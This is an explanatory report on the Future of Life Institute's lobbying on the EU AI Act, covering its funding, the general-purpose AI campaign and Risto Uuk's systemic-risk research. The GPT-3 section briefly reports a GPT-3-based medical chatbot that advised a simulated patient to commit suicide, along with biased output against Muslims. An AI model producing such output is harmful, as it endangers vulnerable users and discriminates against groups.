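# Mark Brakel, Risto Uuk and the Future of Life Institute's work on EU AI policy

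## The people, the organisation and the law they work on

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence. It began working in the European Union in 2021 by hiring Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher trained in philosophy. In April of that year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Brakel and Uuk have worked on the Act since then, first on the draft and later on the detailed rules for applying it.

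### FLI and its reasons

In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI says its mission is to "steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large ...". Its staff make grants, run public campaigns and lobby governments. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs the board and Anthony Aguirre is chief executive.

Companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work). FLI's case for working on AI rests largely on the claim that the pursuit of profit will push them to cut corners on safety without independent oversight. As evidence it cites its AI Safety Index, for which a panel of outside experts assessed six developers in 2024, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The panel concluded that the companies openly pursuing AGI lacked adequate strategies for keeping such systems under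 human control. FLI chose the panel, so the Index is not neutral evidence, though the panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has his own reputation to protect. FLI concludes that promises from companies are not enough, and Brakel told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient" when sixteen firms made voluntary safety commitments before a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many readers worry about threats to humanity's survival, and named two priorities for Europe. The first was to reduce the risk, including existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI. On the *About us* page of its website on the AI Act, FLI describes this priority more mildly, as promoting the beneficial development of AI. The second was a treaty on autonomous weapons. In its entry in the German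 parliament's Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FLI says such a treaty should ban autonomous weapons that operate outside meaningful human control and set limits on the rest.

### Brakel and Uuk

Brakel studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies. He then served at the Dutch embassy in Iraq and worked on Middle East policy from The Hague. In January 2022 he was FLI's Director of European Policy, responsible for advocacy with the EU institutions in Brussels and with national governments. FLI later widened the post beyond Europe. Its annual report for 2024 lists him as Director of Policy, and he still had that title in April 2025 on the website of SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, which listed him as a contributor (*Mark Brakel*, 2025). By May 2026 the FLI staff page,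 *Our people*, listed him as Global Director of Policy, and FLI's biography of him, *Mark Brakel*, describes a job that covers advocacy worldwide.

Uuk's career has stayed closer to the AI Act. He has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics. Before FLI, he worked for the World Economic Forum on how AI might lead to good economic outcomes, researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission, and supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists researchers in that field. In January 2022 he was a Policy Researcher at FLI. An undated text on the AI Act website lists him as EU Research Lead, and the annual report for 2024 gives his role as "EU Research". By May 2026 he was Head of European Policy and Research. According to FLI's biography *Risto Uuk*, he is also a doctoral researcher at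 KU Leuven in Belgium and sits on the Estonian government's AI advisory board. FLI also writes there that he "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, but this claim needs evidence from outside FLI.

The European team has always been small. In early 2022 it was just Brakel and Uuk, who were advertising for an EU policy analyst. The May 2026 staff page lists twenty people under policy, but only Uuk's title mentions Europe. Others work on subjects that cross borders, such as Anna Hehir on military AI and Imane Bello on multilateral engagement, and another colleague covers the United Kingdom. But job titles don't fully show who lobbies in Brussels, and FLI counts more people in its own declaration to the EU than the titles suggest.

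### Money and lobbying

FLI hardly needs to raise funds, which is unusual for a campaigning group. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme soon after its founding. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it by far its largest donation, part of which serves as an endowment. FLI states on its *Finances* page that it takes no donations from large technology companies, AI developers or governments, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, does have a role as one of its five directors, who are all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy.

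In 2024 FLI had income of about $85,000 and spent $17.4 million, including $5.3 million on policy work worldwide. Its spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it in grants to other charities. According to the audited *Financial Statements* for that year, $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related non-profit whose board includes Aguirre. FLI attributes the money to funds that function as an endowment, so the foundation probably holds the proceeds of earlier gifts, but neither document traces them to a donor.

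Buterin no longer considers himself closely aligned with FLI, the cryptocurrency exchange BingX reported in *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected FLI to raise at most $25 million from the tokens he donated, but it raised around $500 million. He thought the organisation had turned from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. The gift was unconditional, so his objection does not bind FLI, which is independent of its largest donor in practice as well as formally.

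Only a small share of the money goes to lobbying in Brussels. Organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions declare their interests and staff in the public EU Transparency Register. Those that register as non-commercial have not had to declare a budget since September 2021, according to the entry on another AI policy non-profit, *The Future Society* (2024), on LobbyFacts, a site that republishes the register's data. FLI still gives a figure. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes its statement that it spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in the 2024 financial year, covering salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. At 2024 exchange rates, that is a little under a tenth of FLI's policy spending. The same entry lists six people who lobby for part of their time, equal to 3.25 full-time posts, and no current passes to the European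 Parliament. An AI model checked the entry against the register in March 2026, and the wiki's headline mistakenly gives the sum in dollars, so the quoted statement is more reliable than the wiki's summary.

Technology companies declare far more. AppleInsider, in *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, published figures that two groups critical of corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had compiled:

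| Organisation | Declared annual EU lobbying budget | Multiple of FLI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| FLI (2024) | €0.45 million | 1 |
| Google | €4.5 million | 10 |
| Microsoft, Apple, Amazon | €7 million each | 16 each |
| Meta | €10 million | 22 |

The ten largest lobbying spenders in the digital sector together declared €49 million (Euronews, 2025), about 110 times FLI's budget. The totals have grown since, and Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* put Amazon at €9 million and Apple at €8 million in 2026.

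These numbers are not directly comparable. A company's declaration covers everything it lobbies on, including competition, privacy and online platforms, and the share that concerns AI is unknown. On the other hand, the companies also reach lawmakers through groups they help to fund. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, the Dutch research organisation SOMO describes trade associations, think tanks and economic consultancies that take money from large technology firms and repeat their arguments, though several of those groups told SOMO that their funders do not decide their positions. Outside its declared budget, FLI also gave $8.4 million in grants in 2024, although none of the grants it highlighted that year was for work on EU law. Even with generous allowance for all this, FLI spends little compared with the companies whose products it wants regulated, so any influence it has had must come from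 something other than the amount it spends.

### Risk tiers and intended purpose

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which covers apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

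High-risk uses, the tier below the bans, are legal but carry heavy duties. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI used as a safety component in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. An outside body does this check for some products, but the provider may do it alone for many others. Limited-risk systems mostly carry transparency duties. For example, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and video games fall in the lowest tier, for which the Act adds almost no duties.

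A system usually falls in the high-risk tier because of its "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks documents by how well they fit a description. The risk is minimal if the company markets it for searching an archive, but if it markets the same code for ranking job applicants, the program is high-risk and all the duties above apply. A customer who buys the archive tool and uses it for recruitment has changed the intended purpose and takes on the duties of a provider.

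The idea comes from EU product-safety law, where a manufacturer tests a machine for the job it is meant to do. Its advantages are that it leaves harmless uses alone and puts the burden on whoever decides what the product is for. SOMO objects that treating AI as a product gives too little attention to human rights and hands important details to the private bodies that write technical standards. FLI's difficulty was that a test of purpose gives no clear answer for a large language model, which can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, and whose developer may have no particular use in mind. Such general-purpose AI became the centre of FLI's campaign. In its entry *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) in the German Lobbyregister, FLI named the regulation of general-purpose models as its aim for the whole Act.

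### How an EU law is made

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law of this kind. It first gathers expert advice, often publishes a white paper (a discussion document that sets out options), and invites comments. Outside groups can have a lot of influence at this stage, because everyone involved later will be amending the Commission's text. FLI submitted comments on the 2020 AI white paper and published an open letter from European AI researchers. It lists both in *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. Industry was involved earlier and in greater numbers. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on AI ethics in which, by SOMO's count, 37 of the 56 members represented the technology industry.

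The proposal then goes to two bodies, which work on it in parallel. In the European Parliament, committees appoint a lead member, the rapporteur, who drafts a report. Other members table amendments, the committees vote, and the full Parliament adopts its position. Lobbyists there try to persuade individual members, and a group with few staff can influence the text by supplying a workable amendment at the right time. FLI published its position paper in August 2021, a few months after the proposal and nearly two years before the Parliament's vote in June 2023.

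The Council represents the governments of the member states. Their officials go through the text line by line in a working group. The country that holds the Council's presidency, which changes every six months, chairs the meetings and writes the compromise drafts. The Council can adopt such a law by qualified majority, which normally requires 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a few large countries together can block it. The officials get their instructions from ministries at home, so an organisation that lobbies only in Brussels will miss much of this process. Brakel and Uuk said in 2022 that they had been in contact with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, among others. They also said that France, Czechia and Sweden were important; these countries held the presidency one after another from January 2022 to June 2023. In October 2022, during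 the Czech presidency, FLI published a civil society letter on general-purpose AI.

Once both bodies have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in trilogues, closed talks that produce the final text. The public does not normally see the drafts as they change. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) that this secrecy tends to favour lobbyists with good connections and large budgets. An outsider has to rely on contacts among the negotiators, leaked drafts, governments that can still change the Council's line, or the press. Influence is also harder to trace from the public record, because a clause may appear in the final text with no sign of who suggested it. The AI Act's trilogues ended in December 2023. Parliament and Council formally approved the result in 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

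Much was still undecided even then. The Act leaves detailed procedures to implementing regulations, which the Commission adopts. The Commission usually publishes a draft for comment, and a committee of national representatives votes on it. Guidelines, codes of practice and technical standards fill in other parts. This work draws less press attention than the trilogues and gives specialists more opportunity to contribute. In November 2024 FLI sent comments on the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. FLI's staff that year also included Tim Schreier, an adviser on technical standards. The Commission can also propose amendments to the Act itself, and these pass through Parliament, Council and trilogue like any other law. The ninth ban was added this way, through an amending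 law known as the AI Omnibus.

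## The campaign to bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act

### The gap in the 2021 draft

The Commission's 2021 draft judged risk by intended purpose, so a company could offer a large language model for no particular use and stay outside the high-risk tier, whatever its customers later did with the model. The Commission knowingly left out general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, the Commission thought no definition was necessary "as only high-risk use is regulated".

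There is some sense in that. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model must still meet the high-risk duties, but it may be unable to, because some of them concern training data and design choices that only the model's developer knows about. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) treats the draft's heavy reliance on intended purpose as a shortcoming, and its subtitle compares the exercise to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

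The term "general purpose AI" entered the Council's text in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency proposed an exemption in a new Article 52a. Putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. In 2022 the French presidency reversed this approach and proposed duties for the developers, who would check their own compliance. These duties were lighter than those for high-risk systems. Some governments welcomed the French text, while others didn't want the Act to cover general purpose AI at all.

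### FLI's proposals, 2021 to 2023

FLI had published its first position paper on the draft, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), that August. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, summarises the relevant demand as a complete risk assessment of each system instead of a classification by one use. Eryk objects that the Commission's draft would regulate an AI that graded students, but not the same AI when it recommended biased teaching material. The position paper also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which tended to write about violence when a sentence mentioned Muslims. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a commentary on a Utrecht website about digital ethics, FLI wanted the assessment to cover all of a system's intended uses as well as foreseeable misuse. A developer that declared no intended use would still have had only misuse to assess.

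In March 2022, FLI proposed legal text to close the Act's gap on general-purpose AI. The text appears in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which lists Brakel as the contact, and again two months later in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which lists Uuk. It would add a definition to Article 3 covering any system that performs generally applicable functions and has many purposes, intended or not. FLI used image recognition as an example. A program that finds only skin cancer or only potholes has a single purpose, while a general-purpose system may do both and much else.

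Article 4a would require the developer to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". The developer would also have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, give safety information to customers, check regularly for new risks and register the system in an EU database. Under Article 4b, a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products, would have to carry out a conformity assessment before the system was sold. Article 4c made the original developer a provider by default. A company that adapted the system for a high-risk use would become a provider too, so both would have duties.

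FLI defended this partly as a saving for small firms. Hundreds of products may be built on one model, and a single check at the source costs less than hundreds of checks by companies that cannot see inside it. But high-risk rules were difficult to apply to something with no defined use. Microsoft objected in a letter to the Czech presidency that autumn that a developer cannot comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. FLI concedes part of this point with its phrase about the fullest possible extent, but does not say where the limit lies.

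In October 2022, FLI and nine other organisations, among them Access Now and European Digital Rights, sent MEPs the letter *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They proposed that developers handle risk management, data governance, documentation and testing of the model, and that the companies using it handle human oversight and any checks specific to their own high-risk use. The alliance probably helped FLI in Parliament, where European Digital Rights was among the ten organisations with the most recorded meetings on AI.

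The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later implementing act. Its Article 4c exempted developers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. Parliament's position of June 2023 set separate duties for "foundation models", large models on which other applications are built. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) responded to both texts in *FLI Position Paper*.

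Brakel and Uuk wanted a single category for all general-purpose AI. Anthropic sold its Claude model only as a stand-alone product at the time, so by their reading it might not count as a foundation model, while OpenAI's GPT-4 would. A developer could therefore avoid the stricter rules for foundation models by refusing to let European firms build on its model. They also asked for "know your customer" checks, as in banking. Developers would ask business customers how they planned to use the model, check regularly that they were keeping to those plans, and restrict access if they found a risk. Because this would give large companies information about smaller companies' business, Brakel and Uuk proposed a recital against collecting information that could harm competition.

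The paper again called for outside assessment. It also called for deleting the Council's Article 4c, because a developer could use a line in its terms to shift every duty to its customers. It proposed an independent AI Office that would talk regularly to developers and civil society, learn of planned releases and give vetted researchers access to models. Brakel and Uuk wanted the duties in the Act itself because an implementing act would take longer.

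### What counts as general purpose

All of this depended on a workable definition. The Council's definition covered systems that a provider intends for "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition, translation or pattern detection. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, objected that this definition might include linear regression, a basic statistical method. They cited a survey in which 45 per cent of EU start-ups thought their products were general-purpose and another 13 per cent were unsure. FLI's draft of March 2022 had listed almost the same functions as the Council's.

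Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of FLI, with Aguirre, Uuk, Claire Boine and Matija Franklin, had offered a replacement definition in October 2022. They defined a general-purpose system as one that can do "a range of distinct tasks", as it stands or after adaptation, including some that nobody "intentionally and specifically" trained it for. The civil society letter used this definition, which leaves open what makes two tasks distinct and how many a system must be able to do. The 2023 paper examines four possible tests.

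One approach is based on quantity: regulators would keep a list of tasks and set a minimum number that a system must be able to perform to count as general-purpose. The result would depend on how finely the list divides up work. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, while the American occupational database O\*NET has about 19,500 and counts recommending an economic policy and advising on one separately. A developer could also aim to stay just below the threshold.

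Performance is how well the system does each task. A crude autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but the report would be useless. Benchmarks could measure performance, but officials would have to choose which ones to use, and developers would have a reason to understate what their systems can do.

A test of adaptability measures how easily a system takes on new tasks with few or no examples. A face recognition program can do little else, but players of the fantasy game AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3, found that the right prompts gave them the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

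The last test is emergence, the appearance of unplanned abilities as a model grows. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, may manage a task that a similar model with one billion cannot. The authors consider emergence good evidence of generality, but its absence proves little and regulators cannot reliably predict it.

They recommended that a system should qualify if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four tests, though they preferred to use them together. They proposed no thresholds, so a regulator could not have applied the scheme as it stood. Not all of FLI's allies wanted a narrower definition. In the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a group of researchers recommended the Council's broad wording as a model because they feared a law that covered only chatbots.

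### The dispute over foundation models

Companies had lobbied against rules for developers since 2022. Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the French proposal moved the whole burden to their makers. The software trade group BSA (2022) led ten associations in a joint statement against including such systems. The United States government warned the Czech presidency that the duties would be burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* reported that by autumn 2023 about fifteen associations were asking for developers to be exempt if they prohibited high-risk uses. Brakel and Uuk wanted to delete this exemption.

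The negotiators were nevertheless moving towards a tiered system. In October they were considering independent audits for the most capable models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Then on 9 November France, Germany and Italy turned against any rules for foundation models at a Council working group, and Parliament's representatives reportedly broke off a meeting two hours early (Tech Policy Press, *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*). Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

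The German, French and Italian governments supported the Act as a whole. They argued that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to their paper, which Rinke quotes in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. In their view, the danger comes from what people do with a model, so lawmakers should not impose untested norms on the model itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, a European body would draw up guidelines, and sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches.

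The principle reflected a hope for European competitors to OpenAI. The French company Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding that year, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. The concern about cost is reasonable, since a small developer must spread the expense of documentation and testing over fewer sales. But many more European firms buy models than build them. The European Digital SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 enterprises, wanted developers to bear the duties because its members would otherwise have to.

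FLI replied within days. *Miles Apart* (2023) compared the joint paper with rival proposals and found that the joint paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models, fewer even than a recent American executive order. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the argument about uses and technology. It argued that OpenAI's models are products in their own right, because OpenAI charges customers for access to them, and that a customer cannot fully repair a bias that came from the training data. On codes of conduct, FLI pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had simply left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. FLI was less fair when it claimed that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since they had proposed a mandatory code with eventual sanctions. Fortune (2023) reported that Tegmark, FLI's chair, also criticised O personally on X for lobbying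 on his former ministerial portfolio.

Brakel and Uuk had already addressed cost in July. They argued that Europe lagged because it lacked computing power, data and talent, and that regulation could help its companies win trust. They cited commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. The comparison shows that a strictly regulated industry can grow, but not that the rules caused the growth. It is also less relevant to start-ups, because the airlines of the 1990s were established companies.

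The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted. Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the German conservative Axel Voss told the press that Parliament could not accept the three countries' proposal. The final trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the foundation-model question within its first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. The Act imposes binding duties on developers but keeps part of the three governments' proposal by letting developers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

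### GPT-3 under three versions of the law

If a start-up bought access to GPT-3 from OpenAI and used it to build a program that ranks job applicants, the 2021 draft would treat the start-up as the provider of a high-risk system. The start-up would be responsible for the quality of data it had never seen. OpenAI would have none of the duties attached to high-risk systems, because it had not declared a high-risk purpose for GPT-3.

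Under FLI's 2022 text, both companies are providers. Before selling GPT-3 in Europe, OpenAI has to look for foreseeable misuse and have a notified body examine its documentation and quality management. FLI's papers suggest problems that such a check might have caught: bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data, and a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 that advised a simulated patient to commit suicide during a test. The start-up remains responsible for the recruitment tool.

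The adopted Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from the systems built on them. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under Article 53, providers of such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Under Article 55, providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

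Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Under a guideline the Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. These criteria do not directly use any of the four tests in Uuk's paper. Compute is a crude proxy for ability, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, whereas methods for benchmarking models remained uncertain, a problem that *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) examines.

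GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about three times the guideline figure and one thirty-second of the systemic-risk threshold. If OpenAI put GPT-3 on the market today, it would have to document the model and inform the start-up. It would not have to carry out the risk assessment in Article 55 unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. Without that designation, the duties closest to those FLI had proposed would not apply to GPT-3, the source of most of FLI's examples of harm in 2022.

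### FLI's requests and the adopted articles

| FLI's request | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI even without an intended purpose (2022) | Article 53 covers all such models on the market, with lighter duties for open-source ones | Met |
| Treat both the original developer and the adapter as providers (2022) | Articles 25 and 53 give duties to each | Met |
| Put the duties in the Act itself (2023) | Articles 51 to 55 | Met |
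| Give safety information to companies downstream (2022) | Article 53 requires information on capabilities and limits, except for open-source models without systemic risk | Partly met |
| Apply the high-risk requirements to developers (2022) | Documentation, except for open-source models without systemic risk; testing and cybersecurity only for systemic-risk models | Partly met |
| Assess foreseeable misuse and new risks (2022) | Article 55, only for systemic-risk models | Partly met |
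| Register every system in an EU database (2022) | Article 52 provides for a public list of systemic-risk models | Partly met |
| Use one category for all general-purpose AI (2023) | One definition of a model, with two levels of duty | Partly met |
| No escape by forbidding high-risk uses (2023) | Article 53 applies regardless, but under Article 25 a ban on such uses still removes the duty to help a customer who ignores it | Partly met |
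| Create a strong, independent AI Office (2023) | Article 64 places the Office inside the Commission | Partly met |
| Outside conformity assessment before sale (2022, 2023) | None; under Article 92 the Commission may evaluate a model itself | Refused |
| "Know your customer" checks (2023) | None | Refused |

FLI did well on who should carry duties but badly on who should check that those duties are met. The refusal of outside assessment was its most serious loss, because FLI thinks companies will cut corners without independent oversight.

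### How much was FLI's doing

FLI's draft articles of March 2022 came before the French presidency's proposal and eight months before ChatGPT, while Brakel and Uuk were in contact with the French government. But the Slovenian presidency had already raised the subject. In its papers, FLI credits Voss with suggesting a version of default coverage in a draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee, and ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, with the argument about small firms. The French text also lacked the outside assessment that FLI wanted.

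The clearest trace of the campaign is in the wording of Parliament's June 2023 position, which defined a general-purpose system as one adaptable to many applications for which it was not "intentionally and specifically designed". Gutierrez, Uuk and their colleagues had used nearly the same unusual phrase eight months earlier, and Parliament probably took it from them or from the civil society letter. The final text dropped that phrase but kept "distinct tasks", which is weaker evidence of influence because Parliament's definition of a foundation model had similar language and drew on work at Stanford University.

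By 2023 FLI was one of many groups in the campaign. Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports 57 signatories to the brief that the foundation produced with AI Now and others, which rejected legal disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility. That December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed FLI, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and Open Future among the groups that wanted requirements for these models. Corporate Europe Observatory's two reports on the lobbying, which draw on internal documents and interviews, do not mention FLI. The reports are about corporate influence, so the omission is only mild evidence that FLI had little influence.

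ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had a larger effect than any position paper. As late as February 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* described strict obligations for general-purpose AI as highly unlikely. Within weeks, Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Voss, despite his earlier interest, objected that this would cover many harmless activities, and Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models instead.

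*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023, was FLI's best-known intervention that spring. It called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Although the letter was not about the Act, a dozen MEPs working on the Act, including both rapporteurs, answered it in April. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised that the Act would include rules specifically for foundation models. No other public response from the negotiators connects FLI so directly with the law. Since the rapporteurs were already working on such rules, the letter more likely strengthened their negotiating position than gave them the idea.

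Some campaigners thought this kind of attention did harm. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk benefited large technology companies by giving them access to senior politicians and drawing attention away from discrimination and other present harms. The criticism applies less well to FLI's legislative papers, in which the institute used biased output and leaked personal data as its main examples and asked for duties that those companies were lobbying to remove.

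## Risto Uuk's research and the EU AI Act newsletter

The adopted Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its recitals give examples of these risks, but the Act does not specify how to classify them or which precautions are sufficient. The AI Office had until May 2025 to settle much of this in a code of practice. In November 2024, Uuk published one study of the risks and another of measures that might reduce them.

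### The taxonomy of systemic risks

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) studied how academics describe large-scale risks from AI. They searched the scholarly databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein, choosing their search terms after a trial in May 2024. When they searched for words such as "societal" and "risk" anywhere in an entry, 13 per cent of the results were relevant. Searching for fixed phrases, such as "systemic risk" and "existential harm", raised this to 25 per cent, so they used fixed phrases.

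The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers separately screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. They then checked the remaining 112 more thoroughly and kept 86. The team identified 13 categories of risk in these: loss of control over AI, erosion of democracy, discrimination, economic disruption, environmental damage, violations of fundamental rights, governance failures, harms to non-humans (animals, and any AI capable of suffering), distortion of information, irreversible social change, concentration of power, security threats, and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, including biased training data, races between developers, and people's habit of trusting machines too much.

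The list is alphabetical and includes risks because academics have written about them. Uuk and colleagues take no position on how likely or serious any item is. They call the result a first version based on a rapid review, and a significant portion of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed. The totals also don't mean much, because some entries overlap. "Indifference to human values" and objectives "misaligned with human intentions" count as two sources, though their descriptions are nearly the same, and the difficulty of regulating a fast-moving technology appears as both a risk and a source. FLI's thinking also had some influence on the search, since an essay by Aguirre, its chief executive, was one of the eight main papers the team consulted when choosing search terms.

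The breadth of the result is still informative, because the team searched for catastrophic and existential risk, but the results also included bias, jobs and pollution, which it had not searched for.

### The survey of mitigation measures

In the other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked specialists which precautions would work. The team began with 37 measures from the literature and cut the list to 27 after fifteen people rated them in June 2024 at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California. The remaining measures ranged from filtering dangerous requests to registering large training runs with a government.

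The team approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It found them through influential papers, recommendations from colleagues and its own professional networks. Seventy-six completed the survey, a response rate of 25 per cent. The team excluded answers from another 29 who started the survey but did not finish it.

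For each measure, the experts said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or chose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They also picked the ten measures that they thought would work best together. Three measures did best on both counts:

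| Measure | What it involves | Experts who agreed, lowest and highest of the four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | Providers tell governments or other relevant bodies about harms, near misses and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | Providers assess foreseeable misuse and test for dangerous abilities | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | Government or independent auditors get technical access and judge the model's safety | 62–87% |

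Almost two-thirds of the experts included outside audits among their ten measures. This result suited FLI, which had argued for compulsory outside checks before negotiators left them out of the Act a year earlier. "Know your customer" checks, which Brakel and Uuk had asked for in 2023, scored relatively low, and 9 per cent of the experts thought them infeasible, the highest share for any measure. Uuk published this result even though it did not suit FLI, which is some evidence that the survey was reported honestly.

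The survey can show which precautions experts would try first and where specialists in different fields agree, but not whether a precaution works, because nobody measured accidents, attacks or biased decisions before and after a company adopted it. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law demands each measure, companies carry it out properly and a capable regulator supervises them. That is a sensible way to compare measures, but it leaves out much of what makes audits difficult in practice. Several respondents pointed out that auditors lack standard methods and may lack independence. At least 91 per cent of the experts accepted every measure as feasible, but this is weaker support than it seems, because it means only that they did not tick the box for "not feasible".

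The sample also underrepresents industry, which made up 17 per cent of the people approached but only 8 per cent of those who answered, or about six people. That works out to a response rate of roughly one in nine for industry experts, compared with more than one in four for those from universities and non-profits. Those six would have known most about what the measures cost, but the survey did not ask about cost. Uuk and his co-authors acknowledge these weaknesses, and add that agreeing that a measure would reduce a risk is not the same as wanting it in law.

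### Extreme risk and present harm

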